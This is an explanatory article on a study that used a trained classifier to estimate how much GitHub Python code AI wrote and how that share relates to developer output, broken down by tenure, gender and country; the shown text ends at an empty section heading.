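# Who uses AI to write code and who gains from it: the Complexity Science Hub study of GitHub developers

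## What did the study measure, and how?

*Who is using AI to code?* is a study of how software developers use generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or program code on request. Its authors are Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke. All four work at the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, and three also hold university posts in Utrecht, Budapest and Linz. The journal *Science* published the study online on 22 January 2026 and in print on 19 February.

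The researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on six years of public work by 160,097 developers. They then compared each US developer's use of AI with the amount of code that developer produced. They estimate that by the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of US developers' Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). AI use at that level was associated with 3.6% more output, and the gain appeared only among experienced developers. All of these results depend on the program's ability to detect AI-written code, so its errors affect them too.

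A first version of the study came out in June 2025, and some of its numbers changed before publication. That version's appendix describes the method in more detail than the main text of the published article, though the authors may have changed some of the settings in revision.

### Why look at the code itself?

Most earlier evidence on who uses AI at work came from surveys. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, for instance, estimated that between 1 and 5 percent of work hours involve help from generative AI, and their respondents reported time savings worth 1.4 percent of all work hours. The wide range fairly reflects how imprecisely people recall their own working week. Daniotti et al. (2026) add that workers may under-report AI use for fear of being judged. They also point out that many surveys cover a single country, and that rates from different countries are hard to compare because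 the surveys differ in their dates and in how they weight the answers.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or tasks by chance to have AI or not, so they can attribute any resulting difference to AI. But they usually record only who had access to AI, not who used it. A developer who receives a licence for a coding assistant and never opens it is counted the same way as a colleague who uses it all day. The result is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered a tool. Trials and surveys also tend to be too short to catch effects that build up slowly.

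Daniotti et al. wanted to measure how much each developer used AI over years without relying on anyone to remember or report it honestly. Finished code makes this possible if a program can distinguish AI-written code from human-written code.

### GitHub and the sample

The study measured a developer's output by the number of commits they made in a quarter on GitHub, a website where developers store code and work on it together. Each project there keeps a full history of its changes as a series of commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with an author and a time. A commit counts as one whether it corrects a single typing error or adds a thousand lines.

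A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job, such as taking a list of prices and returning the average. The authors label individual functions as written by a human or by AI. A library is a package of ready-made code that a program imports for a purpose such as plotting or database access. The authors count the libraries a developer imports to try to tell whether that person is moving into new kinds of programming.

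Daniotti et al. collected the commits that 100,097 US developers made to open-source Python projects. They added random samples from China, France, Germany, India and Russia, drawing 2,000 developers per country for each year from 2019 to 2024, or 60,000 in total. They extracted 5 million functions from the combined set of about 31 million commits. According to the first version's appendix, they assigned developers to countries using the locations stated on their GitHub profiles, which closely matched locations from internet addresses. The study excludes developers who leave the field blank.

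The study follows the same American developers from quarter to quarter, and it uses only their data to analyze output. For the other five countries it uses yearly snapshots, which are enough to estimate each country's AI share (the fraction of functions written by AI) and compare it with the American share. The comparison with China is the least reliable because many Chinese developers use a rival platform, Gitee, and those who use GitHub may not resemble the rest.

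The study covers public Python code, so the title of Complexity Science Hub's press release, *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, goes well beyond the data. Companies keep most of their code private, and habits may differ in other programming languages. Daniotti et al. respond that most commercial software builds on open-source code, and that their US figure is close to the adoption rates claimed for coding work at Microsoft and Amazon. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the company figures come from press reports and the companies may not count AI-written code the way the study does.

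The data stop at the end of 2024, before coding agents (AI tools that write and edit code over many steps) came into wide use. The AI tools in the study are therefore mostly chatbots used in a separate window and assistants that suggest the next few lines of code.

### Training the classifier

The detector is a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether AI wrote a function. Training one requires a large set of functions whose origin is known.

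The authors needed code that was certainly written by people, and nobody can be sure of that for a function that appeared on GitHub in 2023. They therefore took functions from 2018, when no language model could write usable code. But programming style changes over time, and a classifier whose only human examples came from 2018 might label newer human code as AI-written. To reduce that risk, the authors added later human-written functions from the HumanEval datasets for 2022 and 2024. These are collections of short programming problems with solutions, which researchers built to test whether language models write correct code. In the first version, the human examples from all sources came to 4,000 functions. The later examples only partly address the change in style, because neat solutions to small puzzles are weak evidence of how working developers wrote in 2024.

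For the AI examples, the authors made a counterpart to each human function in two steps:

1. They gave the human function to one language model and asked it to describe in English what the function does, including what goes in and what comes out.
2. They gave that description to a second language model and asked it to write a function that does the job.

For example, if the human-written function reads a file of temperatures and returns the hottest day, the first model describes that in a sentence or two, and the second model writes its own function from the description alone. Because both functions do the same thing, the classifier has to find differences in how the code is written and cannot rely on AI code tending to be about certain topics. The second model never receives the original, so it cannot copy the human author's variable names or layout, as a model asked to rewrite the code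 directly might. The models in the first version were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, all from OpenAI.

The authors then used GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code, to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that a classifier can process. The model takes in a function's tokens (the words and symbols of the code), its comments, and its data flow (which variables supply values to which others). Two functions with similar wording can therefore have different vectors if their data flow differs. According to the appendix of the paper's first version, GraphCodeBERT handled at most 512 tokens per function and the authors cut off the rest, so the classification of a very long function depended on its opening.

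A final layer converts the vector into two scores, one for "human" and one for "AI", which a standard formula turns into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of AI = exp(AI score) / [exp(AI score) + exp(human score)]

During training, the researchers adjusted this layer and all of GraphCodeBERT's own parameters together to move the probabilities towards the known labels, penalizing confident mistakes most heavily.

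### How accurate is it?

The classifier reached a ROC AUC of 0.96 on functions it had not seen in training. This means that when one AI-written and one human-written function are chosen at random, the classifier gives the AI-written one the higher score 96% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (the share of AI-written functions flagged as AI) against the false positive rate (the share of human-written functions flagged as AI) for every possible cut-off score. Lowering the cut-off catches more AI-written functions but also flags more human-written ones. Daniotti et al. also report an average true positive rate of 0.95.

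These numbers are good, but the test favored the classifier. In the first version, the authors set aside a fifth of the labelled functions for evaluation. The classifier had not trained on these functions, but they were produced with the same procedure, language models and prompts as the rest. The authors also used them to decide which of ten rounds of training to keep, which tends to raise the score a little. Real developers use other models, ask for code in their own words, and paste in parts of their files for context.

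The authors also ran two harder tests of the classifier, one on code from language models that came out after their data collection ended and one on code from real conversations with chatbots. The classifier still worked, "albeit with somewhat lower accuracy", and retraining it on output from the newer models improved its performance. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the archive of replication files, lists the newer models as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT logs, and the files for that test cover two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The archive's listing shows no test on real conversations with the newer models.

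Other work on detection gives reason to take the loss seriously. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI code, criticises the field for testing each new detector on a purpose-built dataset with few programming languages and a limited set of language models. The Complexity Science Hub study fits this description, with one programming language and, in the first version, three models from one company. By comparison, *Detection of AI-Generated Code*, which evaluated five detection methods that need no training of their own, used code from 17 language models.

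The study's estimates are more reliable than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, its data end in 2024, when most developers had models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Second, the detected share of AI code rises sharply after the launch of GitHub Copilot, again after ChatGPT, and again after GPT-4 and its rivals. If the classifier were only picking up a slow change in human style, its estimates would not be expected to jump at those dates. The same classifier would be much less reliable on code from 2026 unless it were retrained.

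### From detected functions to an AI share

Even a good classifier gives a biased count. If it flags some human-written functions by mistake, it will count AI code in a year when there was none, and if it misses some AI-written functions, it will count too little in a year when AI wrote everything. The authors correct for both errors and derive the correction in the appendix to the paper's first version.

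Call the true AI share *a*. Call the classifier's true positive rate *t* and its false positive rate *f*. The functions that the classifier flags come from two groups. AI wrote a fraction *a* of all functions, and the classifier catches a fraction *t* of those. Humans wrote the remaining 1 − *a*, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of those. The detected rate *d* is the sum:

*d* = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

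Collecting the terms in *a* gives *d* = *f* + *a* × (*t* − *f*), and solving for *a* gives the correction:

AI share = (detected rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The authors know *t* and *f* from the labelled functions and observe *d* in the GitHub data, so they can compute the share.

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier flags 33% of functions, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 8%. The AI-written share is then (0.33 − 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.08) = 0.25 / 0.87, or about 29%. To check this, suppose AI wrote 287 of 1,000 functions and humans wrote the other 713. The classifier would correctly flag 273 of the AI functions and wrongly flag 57 of the human ones, for a total of 330, or 33%.

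The correction is only as accurate as its two error rates, which come from the labelled set, where conditions are easiest. If the classifier catches only 80% of the AI code that developers commit, a detected share of 33% would mean a true share of 0.25 / 0.72, or nearly 35%, and the formula, which assumes 95%, would understate AI use. If it does catch 95%, but human style has drifted since 2018 so that it wrongly flags 12% of human functions instead of 8%, the true share would be 0.21 / 0.83, about 25%, and the formula would overstate AI use. Both errors are plausible. The study's tests on newer models and real chats provide evidence about the first, while the HumanEval functions and the jump in the share when new tools appear provide evidence about the second.

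The corrected AI share of 29% is a fraction of functions, so it doesn't show how many developers use AI. The same figure could result if every developer used AI for about three in ten functions, or if about three in ten developers used it for everything.

### One developer's share over time

A national figure averages over many functions, so chance errors in classifying them cancel out. But relating AI use to output requires an estimate of each developer's share of AI-written functions in each quarter. Many developers write few functions, so the errors are less likely to cancel out in these individual estimates.

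According to the first version's appendix, the authors solve this by ordering each developer's functions by date and taking a moving average of the classifier's results over a window of eight functions, with the same correction for errors. This tracks how the developer's use of AI changes over time. Many commits contain no function that the classifier can label, so the authors give each commit the AI share from the window nearest to it in time, then average over the commits in each quarter.

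Eight functions give only a rough estimate of one developer's share. With the same illustrative error rates, and each verdict treated as a plain yes or no, a developer with three of eight functions flagged gets a share of about 34%, and one more flagged function raises it to 48%. The formula returns minus 9% if none are flagged and 106% if all eight are. No developer can have such a share, but these values are harmless in an average because they offset errors in the other direction. For a developer whose true share is 29%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of a single window is roughly 19 percentage points.

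A wider window would make the average steadier, because chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of functions. Going from eight functions to 32 would halve them. But a wider window also blurs the moment when a developer took up AI. Somebody who commits two functions a month needs 16 months to fill a window of 32, and by then the average mixes the months before ChatGPT with the months after. The first version of the study used eight as a compromise, and the replication archive contains averages over 4, 8, 16 and 32 functions. The remaining noise matters most when the share is used to explain output, because it pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

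Averaging does not remove errors caused by a person's coding style. The correction uses one false positive rate for everybody, but some people write code that resembles a language model's, with tidy names and a comment above every step. The classifier will overstate their AI use in every window, including those from 2019.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier examines only functions, but developers also use AI to write Python code outside functions, settings files and documentation. When the authors assign an AI share to a commit without functions, they assume the developer used AI there about as much as in nearby functions. That seems reasonable for most people, though a developer who uses a chatbot only for documentation would appear as a non-user.

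The first version of the study also excluded small edits, keeping a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. The rule makes sense because judging whether AI wrote a sixty-line function would reveal little about three changed lines. But small edits are a large part of programming, and much of what early assistants did was finish lines that developers had begun. The study is therefore better at detecting AI that writes whole functions than AI that helps with small edits.

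The study's measure misses AI help that doesn't produce code. A developer may ask a chatbot why a test fails, read the explanation and type the fix by hand. Another may use it to choose between two designs, or to understand someone else's project before changing it. These uses can save hours, but a developer who uses AI only in these ways has a measured AI share of zero. If that developer commits more as a result, the extra output is counted as output from people who appear not to use AI.

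The training set contains functions written entirely by a human or entirely by a model, but code on GitHub can be a mixture of the two. A developer may accept a suggestion, rename the variables, delete half of it and add a missing condition. Daniotti et al. describe their target as code written with "substantial AI assistance", which allows for such mixtures, but they do not say how much assistance is substantial. In practice, whether the classifier counts code as AI-written depends on how much of the model's style remains after editing. Developers who rework AI code thoroughly will therefore appear to use less AI than those who commit it unchanged, even if both request the same amount. If thorough reworking is more common among experienced developers than among beginners, some of the measured difference in AI use between the two groups would come from editing habits.

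## Which developers use AI most?

In 2024, AI wrote 37% of the Python functions from US developers who had just joined GitHub and 27% of those from the longest-standing users. Daniotti et al. found no difference in AI use between women and men. Among the six countries studied, the United States had the highest share of AI-written functions, more than twice China's.

### Newcomers and veterans on GitHub

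The study's stand-in for experience is GitHub tenure, the number of years since a developer's first recorded activity on the site. According to the appendix to the first version of *Who is using AI to code?*, the authors sorted US developers into groups by years of tenure and regressed AI share on group membership. The activity records begin in 2011, so the top group holds everyone with 13 years or more. In words, the model is:

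AI share = average for the newest accounts + difference for the developer's tenure group + individual deviation

The regression's only explanatory variable is group membership, so it gives each group's simple average. It also gives a margin of error for each difference between groups and the share of the variation between developers that is associated with tenure.

The decline is gradual. In the first version, developers with one to three years on GitHub do not differ significantly from newcomers. At four years the AI share is 3.4 percentage points below the newcomers', at eight years 7.6 points, and in the top group 10.2 points. These are different people observed in the same year, so the pattern does not mean that developers give up AI as they gain experience. The first clear difference appears among people who joined by 2020, before GitHub released Copilot. A divide between those who learned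 to program with AI tools and those who learned without them could explain that difference, but not why the gap keeps widening among older accounts.

The gap in AI use between newcomers and the most experienced developers is better established than the rate for either group. The text of the paper's first version gives rates of 41% for newcomers and 28% for the most experienced, but its regression table starts from 46.6% for newcomers. The published rates are lower still. All three sets of figures show a gap of 10 to 13 percentage points.

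Tenure is a poor predictor of how much any one developer uses AI. In the first version's regression, it accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in AI share between developers (R² = 0.008). Some of the remaining variation is noise, because the estimate of a single developer's share is rough. But even if a third of all the variation were noise, tenure would account for only 1.2% of the rest. Assuming equal-sized groups with bell-shaped distributions, the group averages in that table imply that a randomly chosen newcomer would have a higher AI share than a randomly chosen veteran about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if tenure and AI share were unrelated.

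### Is an old account an experienced developer?

Complexity Science Hub calls the newcomers "less experienced programmers", and the print abstract of *Who is using AI to code?* calls them early-career developers. But tenure doesn't measure skill or career stage. Someone who wrote private code at a bank for fifteen years and published a first project in 2024 counts as a newcomer, as does a veteran who opens a second account after changing jobs. Someone who opened an account as a student may have eight years of tenure before their first paid job.

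If such mix-ups are random, they make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose real beginners have an AI share of 40%, veterans have one of 27%, and veterans own a fifth of the new accounts. The new accounts would then average about 37% (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 27), and the true gap of 13 points would look like about 10.

Other errors would widen the gap in AI use between new and long-standing users. Some people open a GitHub account to use Copilot, and some publish their first program only because a chatbot can write it for them. Both groups enter the data as newcomers who use AI heavily, whatever their experience. New accounts may also have more new projects, which need whole functions written, while long-standing users may spend more time on small changes that the study leaves out.

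Editing habits could matter as much, since reworked AI code is harder to detect and there is some evidence that experienced developers rework more. In a survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Lehtinen-Vela describes in *Vibe Shift?*, just under 30% of senior developers said they edited AI output enough to cancel most of the time it saved, against 17% of juniors. With the illustrative error rates used earlier (95% of AI functions caught, 8% of human ones wrongly flagged), the whole 10-point gap would vanish if the classifier caught only about 71% of veterans' AI functions while still catching 95% of newcomers'. Nobody has measured whether such a large difference in detection exists, but a smaller one that accounts for part of the gap seems quite likely.

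### What surveys find about experience

Surveys that ask how often developers use AI mostly match the GitHub result. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 55.5% of about 6,400 developers with one to five years of work experience used AI tools daily, compared with 47.3% of about 13,000 with more than ten years. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) covers a much smaller survey from February 2026, in which 68% of early-career developers and 56% of experienced developers used AI daily at work. In TokyoDev's *AI usage* (2025), developers who constantly used AI to generate code had a median of six years' experience, compared with ten for those who never did.

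People still learning to code are an exception to this pattern. Only 39.5% used AI daily in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, a smaller share than in any group of working developers. Many new GitHub accounts presumably belong to learners, which is another reason not to treat the newcomers' 37% as a figure for junior professionals.

Fastly's survey of 791 US professionals, conducted from 10 to 14 July 2025, instead found heavier AI use among more experienced developers. Of those with at least ten years' experience, 32% said AI had generated over half of the code they released, compared with 13% of those with up to two years' experience. The sample is small and juniors are only part of it, so that 13% is probably a few dozen people at most.

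A larger survey gives the Fastly result some support. For JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the company, which makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 to estimate how much of last month's work code fell into each of three categories:

- code that AI agents generated entirely
- code the developer wrote with some AI assistance
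- code the developer wrote without AI

About a quarter of senior developers put the agents' share above 80%. Fewer juniors did, and juniors leaned more towards writing code themselves with AI assistance. The pattern seems similar across job roles. In the April 2026 survey behind Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 52% of architects, who are usually senior, used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers and 38% of students.

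These results can all be true because the studies measured different things. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day but writes all their own code can be a daily user with an AI share of zero. Fastly counted people whose AI share was above one half, while Daniotti et al. averaged the shares, and the two methods can rank the same groups in opposite order. For example, if every junior has AI write 40% of their code, while a third of seniors have it write 70% and the rest 10%, the juniors have the higher average (40% versus 30%), as in the GitHub data, but more of the seniors are above one half, as in Fastly's.

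The JetBrains question distinguishes between handing a task to an agent and getting help from a chatbot, but the classifier cannot. It can count a function on GitHub as AI-written whether an agent wrote it alone or a junior wrote it with heavy help from a chatbot. If seniors hand over whole tasks and juniors ask for help with each step, juniors could still have more AI-written code in total.

Timing may explain some of the difference too, since the GitHub data end before agents spread and seniors seem to have taken up agents faster. But it can't explain all of it, because early-career developers were still ahead in daily use in February 2026. Seniors also don't lead in every survey of how much code AI generates. In the 2026 results of the State of Web Dev AI survey, web developers with fewer years of professional experience tended to generate a larger share of their code with AI, according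 to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026).

All these surveys rely on people's own rough estimates. The averages for JetBrains' three categories add up to 112%, partly because the company had to use the midpoint of each answer range. Our World in Data points out that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting Stack Overflow are probably under-represented. JetBrains set quotas by region and reweighted its answers, including for familiarity with its own products, so its sample should be more representative of the profession.

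The surveys consistently show that the 2024 levels are out of date. Web developers estimated that AI generated 28% of their code in 2025 and 54% a year later (Greif, 2026, *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*). Developers who mainly use Python or Java told JetBrains that agents alone generated about half of their code.

### Women and men

GitHub profiles do not list gender, so Daniotti et al. inferred it from first names. The first version of their study used a program called Gender-Guesser. As *The Legibility Gap* (2026) explains, the program looks up a name in a hand-compiled list and returns one of six answers: female, male, mostly female, mostly male, used about equally by both, or not found. Daniotti et al. counted every developer without a high-confidence answer as unknown, then compared average AI shares by gender, as they had for tenure.

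In that version, women had an average AI share of 41.4%, and men's was 1.5 points lower, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from men using AI 4.6 points less than women to 1.6 points more. That allows for a small gap in either direction but rules out a large male lead, unless names are a very poor guide to gender.

Most earlier research finds that men use AI more than women. LeadDev cites a Harvard Business School analysis of 18 studies with over 140,000 participants as evidence of this gap. The closest comparison for programmers comes from the usage logs of one large technology company. The logs cover 28,698 software engineers from January to December 2024, all of whom already had an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot installed on their work computers (Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*). HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* reports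 that 9% of the men and 5% of the women adopted it in the first month, and that 43% and 31% had done so after twelve months. Age made much less difference. Harvard Business Review's *Research* (2025) gives an adoption rate of 39% for engineers aged 40 and over, compared with 41% for all engineers.

These numbers come from logs, so women under-reporting their use cannot explain them. Wrong guesses about gender also probably didn't hide a gap of that size on GitHub. *Quantifying Indirect Gender Discrimination on Collaborative Platforms* (2021) checked Gender-Guesser against hand-assigned labels for GitHub users and found that it did best on precision for men, meaning that the accounts it labels male usually belong to men. Its female labels may be less accurate, but even if men owned a quarter of the accounts labelled female, a true gap of 12 points would still show up as 9.

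A better explanation is that the two studies counted different things. The company's logs show who took up one tool that the employer provided. The GitHub study estimates how much code came from any AI tool, so it would miss a gap in adoption if the women who use AI use it more heavily. The researchers at the company also traced women's reluctance to a fear that colleagues would see AI use as a sign of incompetence, but on GitHub a developer can paste in a function from ChatGPT without telling anyone. Women who publish code under recognisably female names may also be less worried about such judgments than women in general, though the GitHub study can't test this.

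### Countries

By the end of 2024 the six countries were far apart:

| Country | AI share of Python functions |
|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| Germany | 23–24% |
| France | 23–24% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

The press release puts France one percentage point ahead of Germany, while the print abstract reverses the order. With samples of 2,000 developers per country and year, a difference that small means little. India started late and caught up quickly from 2023.

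Daniotti et al. suggest that AI use is lower in China and Russia because providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic block access there and censorship discourages local use. Many people get around both with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The study does not test either reason, and neither explains why the United States leads Germany and France. Wachs points out in the press release that the leading models come from the United States. The first version of the paper also mentioned differences in regulation.

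China's figure of 12% is the hardest to interpret. Developers who choose GitHub over its Chinese rival Gitee may well be more international and have better access to American models, which would make the figure too high for the country as a whole. It could also be too low if the classifier, which was trained on code from OpenAI models, misses code from Chinese ones.

Wachs expected Chinese models such as DeepSeek to close the gap quickly, and by mid-2026 East Asia seems to have moved ahead, at least in using agents. In the JetBrains survey, 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea had agents generate over 80% of their code, compared with 16% in Europe and the UK.

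## How much more do developers produce when they use more AI?

Daniotti et al. estimate that a US developer whose AI share rises from zero to 29%, the national figure at the end of 2024, makes about 3.6% more commits per quarter. The estimate comes from a regression that compares each developer with themselves over time. Developers also try more new combinations of libraries in quarters when they use more AI.

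### Comparing developers with themselves

Comparing heavy AI users with light ones would tell us little about how AI affects output, because the two groups differ in many other ways. For example, a professional programmer who hardly uses AI may make 200 commits a quarter while a student who uses it a lot makes ten, mostly because programming is the professional's job.

Daniotti et al. instead ask whether the same person commits more in quarters when AI writes more of their code. The appendix to the first version of *Who is using AI to code?* gives the regression, which in words is:

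log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

Each observation is one developer in one quarter. The AI share runs from 0 to 1, and the regression estimates β (beta), the strength of the link between AI share and output. The developer and quarter fixed effects remove stable differences between developers and changes common to everyone in a quarter. The error term covers anything else that affects a developer's output in a quarter, such as a deadline or an illness.

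The developer effect is a separate constant for each person. It accounts for everything about them that stays the same over the years, including talent and the habit of saving work in many small commits. It also removes most of the error that arises when the classifier mistakes a person's own style for a language model's. If the classifier overstates someone's AI share by about the same amount every quarter, the overstatement largely drops out, because the estimate depends only on changes in the share.

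The quarter effect is needed because AI shares rose for most developers at the same time. Without it, the regression would count any general growth in commits as an effect of AI, whatever the cause. But if AI raised everybody's output equally, for instance by improving the free libraries they all use, the quarter effect would absorb that gain and β would not include it.

A made-up example with two developers and two quarters shows how this works:

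| | AI share, first quarter | AI share, later quarter | Commits, first quarter | Commits, later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0% | 20% | 200 | 208 |
| Developer B | 0% | 60% | 100 | 109 |

B's AI share rose by 40 percentage points more than A's, and B's commits grew by 9% while A's grew by 4%, so each extra 10 points of AI share goes with roughly 1.2% more commits. A's 20-point rise in AI share then accounts for about 2.4 points of A's 4% growth, and the remaining 1.6 points count as a trend that both developers share. Comparing the two developers only in the later quarter would instead suggest that AI reduces output, because B uses three times as much AI as A and makes about half as many commits.

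The regression does the same with about 100,000 developers at once. It uses the logarithm of commits to compare percentage changes, so going from 10 commits to 11 counts about as much as going from 100 to 110. The study adds 1 to every count because zero has no logarithm.

A developer who appears in only one quarter adds nothing to the estimate of β, because there is no second quarter to compare. In the first version, each developer appears in only three or four quarters on average, out of a possible 24, so people who publish Python code regularly have the most influence on the result. That version also calculates AI share from the commits made in each quarter, so a quarter without commits has no AI share and presumably drops out. If so, when AI brought someone back to programming after a long break, the estimate leaves out at least the quarters they were away.

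### The 3.6% estimate

A 29% AI share goes with 3.6% more commits, so β is about 0.036 / 0.29, or 0.12. With a 29% AI share, a developer who would otherwise make 100 commits in a quarter would make about 104.

The 3.6% gain applies to a developer for whom AI writes 29% of functions. Because the regression fits a straight line, every 10 percentage points of AI share add about 1.2%, and extending the line to a share of 100% would give a gain of about 13%. Daniotti et al. checked whether the gain grows faster at higher shares or appears only above some threshold, and found little evidence of either. The 13% is still much less certain than the 3.6%, because each window contains only eight functions and many of the very high shares measured for individual developers are probably due to chance.

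AI writes 29% of the functions but output rises by only 3.6%, which implies that most AI-written functions replaced code that people would otherwise have written themselves. If developers had written as much code by hand as before and added the AI's functions on top, their output would have grown by about 41% (29 / 71). Assuming that functions grew in step with commits, a developer who would have written 100 functions without AI now produces 103.6, of which AI writes about 30. Fewer than four of those 30 are extra. Developers may have used the time saved on the other 26 for design, testing, private work or leisure, none of which appears in the count.

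The exact figure depends on how the authors prepared their data. In the first version of the paper, β was 0.073 with a standard error of 0.014. At a 30% AI share, that gives a gain of 2.2% (the text of that version says 2.4%), with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 3.0%. The published estimate of 3.6% is above that interval. Between the two versions, the data shrank from 80 million commits by 200,000 developers to 31 million by 160,097, and the authors may have changed other steps too. The estimated gain is a few percent in both versions, but it isn't reliable to a tenth of a percent.

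The 3.6% is also an average over all developers, although the whole effect comes from the experienced ones. It is an association, and may arise because people use AI more in quarters when they have more code to write.

### Are the extra commits trivial?

AI could raise the number of commits without adding much value. A developer might use it to correct spelling in comments or to make many tiny changes. To test for this, Daniotti et al. reran the regression on two kinds of commit that usually involve more work.

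The first is commits that change several files. The parts of a program depend on each other, so a developer who changes how one file stores dates may have to change every file that reads them. Such a commit typically requires understanding how the files fit together. The second is commits that import a new library into a file, which usually means the program is gaining a new feature.

For both counts, a 29% AI share again goes with about 3.6% more commits. Neither count would have risen if the extra commits had all been spelling corrections, so that explanation is unlikely.

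The checks are still rough. Renaming one variable can change twenty files with little thought, and AI makes such edits easier. A language model may also split a program into more files than a person would, turning some single-file commits into multi-file ones. Neither check measures how long a change took or whether anyone needed it.

### Do developers move into new kinds of software?

The study's second outcome is exploration, meaning whether developers start using libraries, or combinations of libraries, they have not used before. At a 29% AI share, developers add 2.7% more new combinations.

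The libraries in a program suggest what it is for. Python programmers use NumPy for numerical work, Matplotlib for charts and Django for websites. A developer whose projects have always combined NumPy with Matplotlib probably analyses data. If that developer adds Django, they may be building a website to display the results. Fang, Herbsleb and Vasilescu had earlier treated new combinations of libraries as a sign of innovation, and Daniotti et al. do the same.

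The first version's appendix describes how to count what is new:

1. List the libraries and combinations already in use in 2019.
2. In each later quarter, count the ones that are not yet on the list.
3. Add them to the list, so that each counts as new only once.

The researchers looked at which libraries and combinations of libraries were new to each developer, and which were new to the whole dataset. Developers with a higher AI share used more libraries that were new to them, and more combinations that nobody in the data had used before. There was no clear increase in their use of individual libraries that were new to the whole dataset (a coefficient of 0.018 with a standard error of 0.014). This suggests that developers were mostly combining established libraries in new ways, and were not among the first to use new ones.

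Developers could also be adding new libraries because they use AI carelessly. A language model may import an obscure package for something three lines of ordinary Python would do, and a developer in a hurry may leave it in. Daniotti et al. call this possibility "AI slop" and test for it. They first count only the 5,000 most common libraries (library combinations, according to the chart caption), which excludes obscure packages. They then sort libraries into 124 broad categories and count new combinations of categories. If AI had only led developers to replace one charting library with a similar one, this second count should hardly change. Both tests give similar results.

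These tests work well for obscure packages and near-duplicates, but less well for common libraries that a program doesn't need. If a model imports pandas, a popular library for handling tables, to read a ten-line file, the import can pass both tests even though the developer hasn't moved into a new kind of work.

Developers may have tried more new combinations each quarter simply because they committed more, which gave them more opportunities to use something new. Commits rose by 3.6% and new combinations by 2.7%, so developers may have been trying new things at about the same rate per commit as before.

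Wachs makes a stronger claim in the Complexity Science Hub press release, where he says the library results suggest that AI "speeds up learning". The GitHub data cannot establish that, because they show that a library appeared in somebody's code, and a developer can commit working Django code from a chatbot without understanding Django. A better test would be whether the same people keep using the new libraries in later quarters when their AI share is low.

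Later evidence also suggests that developers broaden their work when they use coding agents. Quispe's *Coding Beyond Your Training* (2026) followed 5,838 GitHub developers for 28 months as they took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After their first commit with Claude as co-author, they made 41 more commits a month than developers who had not yet adopted it. They also contributed to 1.5 more projects and used 0.83 more programming languages. A new language is normally a bigger step than a new library, so this is a stronger sign of breadth than the Python results. But some of these developers may have adopted Claude Code just as they began a new project, which alone would raise all three numbers.

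### What a commit count leaves out

Developers decide for themselves when to commit. The developer effect accounts for each person's usual habits, but AI can change those habits, and nobody knows which of two opposite effects on the commit count is larger. Someone who used to write a long function over three days and commit it in three stages may now get it whole from a chatbot and commit it once, so the count falls by two for the same work. But if the chatbot's function has two bugs and the developer finds them a day apart, the original and the two fixes make three commits, where careful handwritten code might have needed one.

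The number of commits also doesn't measure productivity in the usual economic sense of output per hour, because GitHub does not record how long anyone worked. A developer who enjoys programming with AI and spends more weekends on it will make more commits without being any more productive. If AI instead lets someone finish the usual work by Thursday and take Friday off, productivity rises but the number of commits stays the same. The press release's statement that AI "increased programmers' productivity" by 3.6% is therefore looser than the underlying result, which concerns the volume of public Python work. Even that volume could rise because AI makes Python easier for people who used to write in another language.

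The largest omission is code quality, which Daniotti et al. acknowledge and leave to future research. They suggest tracking how projects resolve reported problems, whether projects accept proposed changes, and how much of the code has automated tests. This would require new data, because the developer-by-quarter file described in *Data from* has columns for commits, libraries and AI use, but none for defects, review or the number of lines changed.

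Other research gives some reason to worry about code quality. Metz (2026), in *A.I. Isn’t Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet*, describes two studies from the group of Bogdan Vasilescu at Carnegie Mellon University, who also co-wrote the earlier work on library combinations. Both found that code generators could speed up development at first but also make the code worse, which typically slows a project down later. Commit counts include both the extra early work and the later repairs, so they show the harm only if developers eventually commit less.

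Commits also increase more than finished software does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their use of AI tools, and compared adopters with similar developers. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by a cumulative 140% once interactive agents were added, and by a cumulative 180% with autonomous agents. But with that 180% increase, projects rose by only 50% and releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that still depend on people. People also had to review, test and release the extra code produced with the simpler tools of 2024, though the proportions may well differ.

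## Does AI use cause the extra output?

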